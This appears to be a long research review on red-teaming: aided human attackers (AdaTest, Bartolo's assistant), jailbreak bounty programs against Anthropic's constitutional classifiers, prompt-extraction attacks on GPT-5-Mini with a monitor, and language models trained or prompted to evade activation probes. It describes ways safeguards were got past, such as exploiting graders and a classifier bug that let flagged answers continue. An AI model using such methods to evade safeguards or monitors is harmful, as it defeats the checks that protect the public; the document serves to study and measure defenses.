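The researchers collected 2,000 valid questions in each of 20 conditions. They varied whether the assistant was trained on ordinary questions, questions that people had written to fool earlier models ("adversarial" in the table), or both. They also varied whether it offered the drafts to which it gave the highest probability, those the question-answering model got most wrong, or those on which that model was least confident. In some conditions, the assistant also suggested the answer.

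The table gives the verified fooling rate and the median time per failure for the 18 conditions with drafts. For comparison, workers without drafts had a verified fooling rate of 0.63% and a median time of 192 minutes per failure with no bonus, and 1.86% and 81 minutes with one.

| Task | Assistant trained on | Most likely drafts | Drafts the model got most wrong | Drafts the model was least sure of |
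|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Ordinary questions | 0.62%, 145 min | 4.02%, 29 min | 2.77%, 50 min |
| Bonus | Ordinary questions | 2.25%, 58 min | 4.66%, 29 min | 2.41%, 55 min |
| Bonus | Adversarial questions | 3.09%, 41 min | 6.30%, 21 min | 5.20%, 30 min |
| Bonus | Both | 2.64%, 45 min | 4.86%, 32 min | 4.87%, 28 min |
| Bonus, answer suggested | Adversarial questions | 5.63%, 16 min | 9.46%, 11 min | 7.80%, 14 min |
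| Bonus, answer suggested | Both | 2.90%, 37 min | 9.53%, 13 min | 4.48%, 31 min |

In five of the six rows, workers found failures fastest when they were given drafts that the model already got wrong. With these drafts, even workers who had no bonus and were not trying to fool the model found failures almost three times as fast as bonus-seeking workers did without drafts. In the fastest condition, a failure took 11 minutes instead of 81. Most of this gain came from the higher fooling rate, since the time per question fell only from about 62 seconds to 44.

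This speedup is much larger than the injury tool's, but the assistant did a different part of the work by testing its drafts on the model before anyone saw them. Many drafts probably "fooled" the model only because the question was confused or the proposed answer was wrong, so the worker had to find the ones that were sound or could be repaired. Bartolo and colleagues liken the conditions with suggested answers to checking questions instead of writing them.

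The extra failures didn't reliably make better training data. At these rates, 2,000 questions would include about 190 failures in the fastest condition and 37 in the unaided one. A model trained on questions from the fastest condition scored higher than one trained on unaided questions on two difficult adversarial tests (36.2 against 34.2, and 30.3 against 26.9, measured by overlap with the correct answer). It scored lower on a third adversarial test (48.7 against 53.0) and on a mixture of questions from other sources (55.2 against 58.8). The best results on the two difficult tests came from a condition with a lower fooling rate, in which the assistant offered its most likely drafts and suggested answers. These comparisons hold the number of questions fixed, so they don't count the additional questions that aided workers could write per hour.

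### Proposing where to search next

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, in which a language model proposes complete test inputs and a person decides which to keep. The person opens a topic that contains a few examples, such as negated sentences in restaurant reviews. AdaTest gives GPT-3 about seven of these, usually with the most successful last because the last examples have the most influence, and GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 more. AdaTest runs them all through the target model and shows the person the most likely failures. The person keeps the valid ones and may sort them into subtopics, and GPT-3 uses them as examples for the next batch.

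Repeating this can turn a test that the model passes into one that it fails. One person started with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier gave a probability of 0 of being positive. The person accepted a suggestion about pizza, which raised the probability to 0.28, and then one about Thai escargot, which raised it to 0.6. The last suggestion, "I didn't think the eggs were very good", scored 0.94. It is still obviously a complaint, so the search found a failure without making the correct label doubtful.

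In one experiment, ten people with a background in machine learning had eight minutes at a time to find failures on a given topic. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates. That gain is over another aid, since CheckList generates many tests from a template that the user writes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced CheckList, reports that people new to a task could find significant bugs with it in two hours.

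A second experiment is closer to a comparison with unaided attackers. Twenty-four people without technical training looked for acceptable political comments that Perspective, a commercial moderation system, would label toxic. They worked for five minutes with a score that updated at every keystroke, then for ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

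Some of the tenfold gain could come from practice, because people always did the unaided part first. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice improved people's rate by at most 2.5 times, which is how much their unaided rate rose between their first topic and their second. That still leaves a fourfold gain. The effect of practice alone is probably smaller than 2.5 times, since people had used AdaTest between the two unaided sessions and may have learned from its suggestions.

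The attackers' own knowledge still mattered when they used the tool. Half of the participants were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote comments on behalf of both sides. Reviewers judging comments written for their own side were half as likely to say they might post one themselves if its writer came from the other side.

These studies counted failures per minute, but attackers on the hardened injury classifier needed 26 minutes to find one even with a tool, so AdaTest's speedup may not carry over to such a classifier. The nearest evidence comes from Ribeiro and Lundberg, who retrained models on the failures and searched the same topics again. After an average of about three rounds on one task and four on another, they had difficulty finding more failures, though they had collected an average of only 42 and 56 tests per topic. Even with the tool, people can apparently run out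 of failures they can easily find on a narrow topic quickly.

Retraining also created new failures. A model that had learned to treat neutral statements about immigration as neutral began to treat "I oppose the Muslim ban" the same way. The next round of searching exposed this overcorrection, and further training fixed it. Training on CheckList's templates damaged performance on other topics more often than training on AdaTest's examples did. AdaTest's examples were more varied, but training on those from the first round alone also tended to cause damage, which suggests that repeated searching mattered as well.

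AdaTest also helped a software team that had already searched its model thoroughly for bugs. The model picked out tasks in emails and meeting notes, and the team had used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write training data. In an hour with AdaTest, two team members found many bugs they hadn't known about, including some they thought they had fixed. This was a case study without a control group, but it suggests that when a team stops finding bugs with one method, another method may still find more.

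*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gave users more control over the suggestions. Its version of AdaTest, called AdaTest++, lets users ask for a particular kind of test in plain words, choose from prompts based on experts' strategies, and see all topics in a tree with the number of passed and failed tests in each. Six practitioners used it for half an hour each, on either a sentiment classifier or a question-answering program based on GPT-3, and found 0.83 failures a minute. It's unclear whether the extra control speeds up the search, because no one was tested without AdaTest++ for comparison, and earlier AdaTest studies reported 0.6 to 2 failures a minute on easier assignments.

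### Aided people and a 2025 model

In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) compared aided and unaided testing on a more recent system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Sixteen university students wrote instructions for moderating comments on a campus forum or a restaurant review site. When they found a comment the model misjudged, they rewrote the instructions instead of retraining the model.

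With the aid, a language model proposed difficult comments. If a student marked the verdict on one as wrong, the aid suggested reasons, generated three similar comments to test whether the problem was general, and drafted a change to the instructions. Without the aid, students invented their own comments and changed the instructions themselves. Every student worked with and without the aid, for up to ten minutes each, and the researchers varied the order.

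Students marked 93 of 179 test comments as failures with the aid and 23 of 86 without it. Each person found an average of 5.8 failures instead of 1.4, about four times as many in the same time. The students judged the failures themselves. The extra comments generated around a failure were meant to repeat it, so the number of separate weaknesses probably grew less than the number of failures.

The resulting instructions were better, though. The students labeled 20 real comments according to their own policy, and the model matched those labels more closely when it followed instructions written with the aid (an F1 of 0.69, against 0.56 without it). Some of the improvement may have come from the suggested changes rather than the search for failures. The model was also an ordinary one with unfinished instructions, far from a hardened classifier.

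### Whether suggestions lead everyone to the same failures

A language model tends to generate what is common in its training data, and a tool like AdaTest then prompts it for more suggestions like those the attacker has accepted. Rastogi and colleagues expected AdaTest's suggestions to lack diversity for this reason. If they are right, attackers who use the same tool might find more of a classifier's failures but fewer kinds of failure.

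Within one person's work, the limited evidence points the other way. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker to find translations from English into Portuguese that got people's gender wrong. The speaker divided 20 minutes between working alone and using AdaTest, and found 4 failures alone and 32 with the tool. The unaided sentences combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and their jobs, such as "My mom is a doctor". The failures found with AdaTest had 30 subjects and 27 predicates, including "The woman with the red dress is my best friend". They were clearly not copies of one sentence, but this evidence comes from only one tester on one task.

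The students in Lee and Kahng's experiment covered an average of 13.8 out of 24 categories of comment with the aid and 11.7 without it. The categories described features such as the target of a complaint and how harsh it was. But the aided students also had almost twice as many comments in their test sets (14.2 against 7.9), and a larger set will usually cover more categories. The result therefore doesn't establish that the aid broadened the search at equal effort, though there is no sign that it narrowed anyone's search.

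Both studies measured variety within each person's collection, but the objection is mainly about similarity between people. Suppose ten attackers without a tool find five weaknesses each, for a total of 40 different weaknesses. With a tool, each attacker finds twelve, but they mostly find the same ones, so the group finds only 20 different weaknesses. Each attacker's collection is more varied, but the developer learns about half as many weaknesses.

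The only direct evidence on this point comes from the six practitioners who used AdaTest++. Language model suggestions produced 80% of the failures on one task and 64% on the other, but the practitioners created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. The two people with the most topics relied heavily on suggestions. This is mildly reassuring, but only three people worked on each task. There was also no unaided group, so we can't tell whether the topics would have overlapped even less without suggestions.

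How people use a tool probably matters as much as what it suggests. The practitioners started with ideas from their own lives. One noticed a children's math textbook and asked the model simple math questions. Later they relied more on suggestions, some of which led to new topics. They also tended to look for tests that confirmed their suspicions, and two ignored the arithmetic questions that the model got right. With Bartolo and colleagues' assistant, workers who chose their own answers asked for an average of 0.73 drafts per question, so they must have written at least a quarter of the questions without a draft. Starting from their own ideas, or sometimes working without the tool, should limit how much suggestions make attackers alike.

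Bartolo and colleagues treat the fooling rate as a sign of diversity, but it can't establish diversity because attackers can also raise it by repeating one successful attack, as they did with templates in the hate speech project.

### Practice

Attackers can also improve without any tool. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, three people with postgraduate training in language tried to fool a question-answering model that did not change. In sessions with a single attacker, the share of questions that succeeded rose from 0 to 0.44, then 0.50 and 0.61.

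The sample is very small, with 21 successes and 22 unsuccessful attempts after excluding questions the platform had scored wrongly. These totals fit the four rates only if the first session had between three and five attempts. One possible combination is 0 of 4, 4 of 9, 6 of 12 and 11 of 18. Someone with an even chance on each attempt would fail all of the first four about one time in sixteen, and the later rise from 4 of 9 to 11 of 18 could easily be luck.

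Other factors could have caused the rise. The attackers could skip passages that looked hopeless and did not record how often they did. Topics also varied in difficulty. All four science questions succeeded, but only 8 of 23 sports questions did. In sessions with two people, the rate barely moved (0.57, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.62), although the pairs changed between sessions and may have practiced elsewhere. The paper draws no strong conclusion from so few examples.

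The paper describes more clearly what the attackers learned. They noticed that the model preferred short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot. The passage mentioned a mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean, and the model answered only "South Pacific Ocean". They also asked about causes, phrased questions as a five-year-old might, and asked questions that required the whole paragraph to answer. The paper recommends doing trial runs before data collection starts and keeping a running list of what works.

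A shared list steers attackers towards known weaknesses, as the list given to the hate speech attackers did. Trial runs avoid this and also make experiments fairer. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), which applied AdaTest's approach to images, had each participant practice for ten minutes on a separate object or location before the main test. This made familiarity with the interface less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

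## Paid attackers against the safeguards of current language models

Most attackers in the earlier studies worked for wages or small bonuses and usually needed minutes to find a failure. Since 2024, the AI company Anthropic has offered prizes of thousands of dollars for breaking the safeguards around its language models, and a success can take one person tens of hours. Some of these programs ended with one success or none. Their results are therefore harder to interpret than a fooling rate and depend heavily on who was searching and for how long.

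### Ten forbidden questions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes safeguards that Anthropic built around its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stop it from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's message. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. Language models wrote much of the classifiers' training data, following a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and the researchers added attacks generated by a program.

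A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request it should refuse. Sharma and colleagues worried mainly about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise would need reliable help with most of them. If there were ten steps, each with an independent 60% chance of getting a good answer, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). The real protection is weaker, because a method that works for one step will often work for similar ones, and people can look for missing steps elsewhere.

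The researchers gave attackers ten questions. For each, they had a version of the model without safeguards write several answers, and listed the points those answers usually contained. A language model then checked how many of those points appeared in the answer an attacker obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average unguarded answer, and a universal jailbreak had to produce passing answers to all ten questions.

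Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered. Attackers knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

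The attackers filed 113 reports, of which 85 were relevant and not superseded. None of them passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and no attacker passed on more than six across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the number of hours by dividing the usage logs into time slots and counting a slot as worked if the person sent at least one query in it. They chose the length of the slots to fit the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. The result was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" is close to the lower end. If people exaggerated their hours in the survey, these numbers are too high. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour.

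The system also refused about 44% of the normal traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict for ordinary use. As with the injury filter's low threshold, attackers had difficulty partly because the classifiers rejected so much.

Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Attackers asked harmless-sounding versions of the questions, or obtained very long answers that happened to mention many of the listed points. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers much less useful than the unguarded model's answers. Like the contractors who wrote borderline injuries, these attackers had found an easier way to meet the stated target. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a programming error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged its answer. The researchers didn't count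 this against the classifier, although a real attacker could have used the error just as well.

### How much a search that finds nothing can rule out

Suppose attackers make n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

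If each of 3,000 hours were an independent attempt, the bound would be 3/3,000, or one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Even under this generous assumption, a second program of the same size could find three on average.

However, hours are not independent attempts. Someone who spends ten hours rewording an idea that can't work has tested it about once, and two people who start from the same published method largely repeat each other's work. The bound therefore depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. This table uses an invented number of distinct approaches.

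| What counts as one attempt | Number | Upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of work | 3,000 | 0.1% per hour |
| A person's whole effort | 183 | 1.6% per person |
| A distinct approach | 50 | 6% per approach |

The middle row is probably the safest of the three. It counts each person's work as a single attempt, lasting about 26 hours on average (4,720 ÷ 183). By that count, up to 16 in a thousand similar people could succeed, which is much less reassuring than one success per 1,000 hours. Even this bound is too low if the participants copied one another.

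The attempts must also be similar to the ones the developer cares about, because a bound from this program covers only people with the same skills, tools, feedback and rewards who work for about as long. Attackers had no financial reason to seek more detail once an answer had reached half the unguarded model's score. Anyone who found a universal jailbreak but kept it secret would have counted as unsuccessful.

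### Five days without a success

In a public test soon afterward, in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answered and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

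Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their four methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

If the test had ended after five days, it would have been another search that found nothing. Assuming people worked equally hard every day, they spent about 2,600 hours in those five days without a full success, which puts an upper bound on the success rate of roughly one per 880 hours. In the remaining 1,060 hours, they achieved four full successes, or about one per 260 hours. If the true rate were at the upper bound, the chance of four or more successes in that time would be only about 3%.

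The later hours were therefore probably more productive than the earlier ones. The classifiers hadn't become weaker, since Anthropic left them unchanged throughout the test. Attackers had to pass the questions in order and received feedback from an automated grader, so they had probably learned a lot by the sixth day. The prizes may also have attracted better attackers or encouraged people to work longer. If people worked longer, the hours were not spread evenly and the calculation is only rough.

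The public test is a good reason not to treat 3,000 hours of unsuccessful attacks as evidence about what the next 3,000 will produce, especially when attackers are still learning. It doesn't prove that the earlier bounty hunters missed a universal jailbreak in the system they attacked, because the public test used different questions and gave faster feedback.

### Thirteen successes, then two, five and one

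*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems against paid attackers. The first, like the earlier design, had separate classifiers for questions and answers. The second used one classifier that read each answer together with the question. The third screened every exchange with a classifier that needed little compute and passed suspicious ones to a better classifier. The fourth replaced the screening classifier with a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, and the researchers considered this system ready for everyday use.

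There were eight questions, with the same half-score standard. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack high-risk if it passed on at least six of them.

| System | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk attacks | Queries per high-risk attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier for both | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
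| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Two stages, final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

Four of the attacks on the first system passed on all eight questions, whereas none had passed on all ten in the earlier program. The system's threshold for refusing is a likely reason, since it refused only 0.073% of normal traffic, compared with about 44% for the system that withstood the earlier attackers. The maximum prize had also risen to between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the program.

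The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but that rate is based on a single success in 198,000 queries. At the first system's rate, that many queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The newer designs taken together provide stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate.

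Other changes complicate the comparison. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the prizes for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that answered fewer questions. The lower prizes might have led to fewer reports that passed on six or seven questions, even if the classifiers had been equally easy to break. Anthropic also increased the prize by 5% for each answer that had at least three quarters of the detail in an unguarded model's answer, a small payment for severity of a kind the injury project never tried. Attackers received sample questions with their grading lists, which should have helped them.

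Query counts are also a poor measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that attackers spent 1,736 hours on the final system. The attackers sent 198,000 queries in that time, or about one every 32 seconds. Many of these must have been small variations or the output of a script, so they represent far fewer separate ideas. Successes per query is still a reasonable way to compare programs of different sizes, as long as people work in similar ways in each.

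### Counting the searches that failed

The person who found the only high-risk attack on the final system reported working on it for 30 hours. The time per failure was an estimated 1,736 hours, because that total also includes the hours worked by everyone who found none.

Attackers who passed on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours on the first system, while the only one to do so on the second took 100. This gap doesn't reliably measure how much the safeguards improved, because it compares four successful searches with one and ignores how long everyone else tried.

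If an attacker gives up after 20 hours without breaking the classifier, we know that their first success would have taken more than 20 hours, but not how much more. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving it out makes the classifier look easier to break than it is, and so does recording it as a success at 20 hours.

Suppose six people attack a classifier. Three succeed after 5, 12 and 30 hours, and three stop without success after 8, 20 and 40 hours. The successful attacks averaged about 16 hours, but the six people spent 115 hours in total, or about 38 hours per failure found.

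A discovery curve uses the same data to estimate the chance that an attacker has succeeded by a given time. For each success, we divide 1 by the number of people who were still searching just before it, which estimates the chance of succeeding at that point. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of not succeeding. Multiplying these chances of not succeeding together, up to the given time, gives the estimated share of attackers who would still have found nothing.

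| Hours | People still searching | Share who succeed at this point | Estimated share still without success | Discovery curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 83% | 17% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 in 4 | 63% | 38% |
| 30 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 31% | 69% |

Only half of these attackers succeeded, but the estimate from the curve is that 69% would have if everyone had continued for 30 hours. This assumes that the people who stopped early would have been as likely to succeed as those who kept going. That is doubtful in a bounty program because people often stop when they run out of promising ideas, in which case the true figure would be lower.

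Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, use discovery curves for automated attacks on language models that can use tools. Their program tries up to ten strategies in turn and stops after the first success. The main reason for doubting the curve in human studies, that attackers get discouraged, doesn't apply to a program. They also summarize each curve by adding up its values after each of the ten strategies. This sum distinguishes between systems with the same attack success rate. If the rate is 50%, the sum is 5 when every success comes on the first strategy and 0.5 when every success comes on the tenth, which takes far more effort.

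Companies could publish the same kind of curve for human attackers. They would need the total hours of every participant, including those who found nothing, and the time of each success. Anthropic already estimates hours from usage logs, so this would take little extra work.

### Sharing a bounty among the winners

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) measured effort more directly, by counting attempts on each task. They wanted OpenAI's models to follow an operator's instructions over a user's when the two conflict. In one kind of task, the operator tells the model to keep a PIN secret and the attacker, acting as the user, tries to get it. A short program checks whether the model has broken the rule, so the attacker and a grader have little room to argue about borderline examples.

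The 127 attackers were remote workers in the United States, with educations from high school to a doctorate. They attacked three versions of GPT-5-Mini: the original, one trained further on attacks written by another language model, and that trained version with a monitor that checked each answer. Each person received ten combinations of version and task type.

Workers could win part of a bounty on top of their base pay. For each combination, Guo and colleagues set aside a pool of $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 for 17 workers. Everyone who succeeded on that combination shared the pool.

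| Version attacked | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a success | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 91 |
| After further training | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 448 |
| After further training, with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 607 |

The last column is the average number of attempts per task divided by the share of tasks with a success. For the original model, this is 32.84 ÷ 0.362, or about 91. After further training, workers needed almost five times as many attempts for each success. The success rate fell only to about a third of its original value, but workers also made more attempts per task.

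The paper's own column for success per attempt lists 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%, which would imply about 67, 250 and 500 attempts per success. The most likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues calculated a rate for each task and then averaged the rates. Suppose one worker succeeds on the tenth attempt and another gives up after 90. Their rates of 10% and 0% average to 5%, but together they had one success in 100 attempts, a rate of 1%. Averaging the rates gives quick successes too much weight. The average describes the typical task, while the pooled rate is the one to use for estimating the cost of finding more failures.

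Workers made 60% more attempts per task against the trained model than against the original. Guo and colleagues interpret this as greater effort, but the number would rise somewhat even if workers were no more persistent. Workers presumably stop once they succeed, and they need fewer attempts to succeed against a model that is easier to break.

The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that every attempt on a given version has the same chance of success, and that everyone who hasn't succeeded gives up after the same number of attempts. The reported figures then imply that workers gave up after about 41 attempts on the original version, 56 on the trained version and 45 on the version with the monitor. If they had also given up on the trained version after 41 attempts, the average would have risen from 32.8 to only about 39. It rose to 52.4, so most of the increase seems to reflect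 greater persistence.

This study is useful evidence that paid people will keep trying when success becomes rare. In the hardest condition, workers averaged 43 attempts even though more than nine out of ten tasks ended in failure. The study doesn't show how much the bounty contributed, because every worker could earn one. The results also cover 804 tasks, while ten per worker would have been 1,270. If workers abandoned some of the hardest tasks and the results omit them, the study overestimates both persistence and success.

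The effect of the monitor is less certain than the effect of the training. The success rates of 11.7% and 7.1% correspond to about 31 and 19 successes. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to almost 10 percentage points. Workers also made fewer attempts against the version with the monitor, which alone would lower the share of tasks with a success.

A developer who offers a fixed bounty per failure has to guess how hard failures will be to find, and a bounty that is generous for the original model may be far too low after training. With the shared pool, the payment per winner rises automatically as fewer workers succeed, and the developer never pays more than the pool. If 36.2% of 17 workers succeed, about six people share $510 and receive roughly $83 each. At 11.7%, about two winners receive around $255 each. At 7.1%, there is usually one winner or none,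 and a lone winner would receive the full $510.

Workers also have a reason to keep successful methods to themselves, since each additional winner reduces everyone's share. Guo and colleagues wanted this secrecy because shared methods would make individual workers look more capable than they were. Secrecy also makes the attempts closer to independent, which helps when estimating a success rate. But people may waste time on ideas that others have already found useless. A developer who mainly wants training examples might do better with some sharing, provided the attackers don't all copy the same method.

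A pool also doesn't guarantee that anyone will start, because an attacker who thinks a task is impossible expects to earn only the base pay, however large the pool is. Paying for time as well as success, as Guo and colleagues did, reduces that risk.

### What specialists found

A few specialists may find failures that the many people in a bounty program miss. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside their bounty program found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Within the program, no single attack had obtained answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as the unguarded model's. A bound calculated from the bounty hunters' failed attempts would therefore have been of little use for predicting what these experts could do.

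The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a team that specializes in such attacks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The team needed 10 minutes of expert time to get answers to requests about biological misuse from the first, and more than seven hours from the second. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

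These times support the claim that some safeguards had become much harder to break, but the factor of 40 is imprecise. The team broke the first system in 10 minutes because an attack that was already public worked on it, but they had to invent an attack for the second. The factor therefore partly reflects the difference between applying a known method and discovering a new one. A new system that was vulnerable to a public attack would again take only minutes to break.

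Each of these times also comes from a single search. By the same calculation as for the injury contractor's one unaided success, a success after seven hours is compatible with an average time of about 2 to 280 hours. The team's earlier experience makes the result more informative than this calculation suggests, but repeated searches by several teams would be much better evidence.

Safeguards had also improved unevenly. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described a model that took his team at the institute about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. For recent models from different companies, he gave times from about 30 minutes to five hours. He called the time needed for an attack a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

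More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute found in results from a public competition that a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributes the larger improvements in resistance to companies' investment in defenses, such as classifiers and additional training.

The specialists were probably improving as well. Davies said that whenever developers had made progress over the previous two years, his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks. With its skills from six months earlier, the team might have needed even longer than seven hours to break the second system.

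## Models that imitate or replace the human attacker

The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system used automated tools, but a program can also write the attacks itself. Attacks then take little human effort, and a developer has to decide which parts of the search still need people. Some researchers have trained a model on attacks people had written. Others have had a language model attack the classifier directly and learn from the results.

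### Imitating a fixed set of human attacks

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, started with the roughly 16,900 sentences from the first round of Adversarial NLI. They trained T5, a language model about as good at the task as BERT, to produce each attacker's sentence from the passage and the correct label. They then used T5 to generate new sentences and trained BERT on these along with the human ones.

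Ziegler and colleagues had argued that a program able to label attacks better than the classifier could replace the classifier. The generator avoids this problem because it is given the label and only has to write a sentence that fits. But when the researchers checked 100 of its sentences, only 39 fitted their labels, compared with about 33 expected from guessing among three labels. In a second version, a small additional classifier monitored the generator's internal activity and steered it toward the intended label after each word, which raised the number to 78.

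The second version mostly recombined phrases from the human attacks. One attacker had written about population growth in Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort, and the generator produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016".

The table gives BERT's accuracy on attacks from all three rounds. None of the training data came from the second or third round.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
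|---|---|---|---|
| First-round human attacks | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Same, plus automatic word swaps | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Same, plus imitations (first version) | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Same, plus imitations (second version) | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Imitated attacks raised BERT's accuracy on the later rounds from slightly below chance to between 6 and 10 points above it, and they took almost no human time to produce. But BERT still got more than half of the later sentences wrong, and its accuracy on ordinary inference tests fell.

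The word swaps came from a program that replaces the words that most influence the classifier. Of its correctly labeled sentences, 98% fooled BERT, compared with 87% and 88% for the two imitators. But training on the swaps lowered accuracy in the first two rounds and barely changed it in the third, so a high fooling rate is a poor guide to which attacks are worth training on.

The first version's success is hard to explain when so many of its labels were wrong. BERT may have learned which wordings tend to go with which label, much as dmz suspected the injury classifier had learned the style of the attacks. Crowdworkers also wrote the later rounds, so the same patterns could recur there. Testing BERT on the sentences without their passages would show how much of the gain came from wording alone.

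Sinha and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful message above a random harmless one, on hate speech messages from Vidgen and colleagues. Imitating second-round attacks with the second version raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 on other messages from that round. The gains on the next two rounds were smaller, from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, and could be chance because the standard errors were about 0.02.

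These results are consistent with the generator mainly producing more of the kinds of failure people have already found. The imitations did not help when the generator had 100 human examples, but with about 1,000 they gave a modest gain on later rounds. The experiment probably overstates the benefit of imitation, because nobody attacked the retrained BERT. The sentences in later rounds were written to fool other models, and a person attacking the new BERT would have looked for whatever it still got wrong.

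### A model of how people disguise spam

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik asked people to alter ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter, and used the results to build a model of human evasion. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, used this model to generate evasions for training a filter, and tested the filter on the emails people had actually submitted. It caught more of them than a filter trained without the evasions.

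This evidence is weaker than that from the later rounds of Adversarial NLI. The evasion model came from the same experiment as the test emails, so the test may have favored it. Again, nobody attacked the retrained filter.

Li and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a general version of the method, in which a simulated attacker edits every malicious message in the training data, the filter trains on the successful edits, and the cycle repeats until the attacker produces nothing new. At that point the training data already contain the attacker's best reply to the current filter, so

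error against the simulated attacker ≤ error on the final training data

Both errors are totals over the training messages. The guarantee is useful if real attackers behave like the simulated one, but it doesn't cover a person who thinks of a different edit.

Li and colleagues found that people were much less effective than programs that searched for the best evasion, and concluded that automated attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings. But those programs changed word frequencies directly and did not have to produce an email that a victim could read.

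### Attackers that keep a record

Current language models can attack a classifier without any human examples. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, attacked a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The probe flagged high-stakes conversations, where a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-5 wrote conversations in batches, another model judged the correct label for each, and GPT-5 received the results before writing the next batch.

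GPT-5 succeeded in 8% of its attempts to get a high-stakes conversation past the probe in its first batch, and in 64% in the second half of the batches. Its success rate at causing false alarms rose from 20% to 88%. One false alarm was about a 99-cent set of digital brushes whose license was full of legal warnings.

Nobody retrained the probe between batches, so GPT-5 could keep exploiting one weakness. The success rates therefore don't show how many weaknesses it found. The labels are also uncertain. Blandfort and Graham checked a few by hand and disagreed with some, including a high-stakes label for a user who had trouble updating the mailing address on an investment account.

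Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, added retraining and a written record. In each of ten iterations, a language model acting as the attacker made about 150 attempts at each type of error. A judge model labeled the attempts. Successful attempts labeled with high confidence went into the training data, each with a slightly edited copy that had the opposite label. The judge also updated a short summary of which ideas had worked, failed or been exhausted. After each retraining, it listed the kinds of failure that training now covered, the kinds of conversation the probe already handled, and the regions not yet explored. The attacker received this summary instead of the full history.

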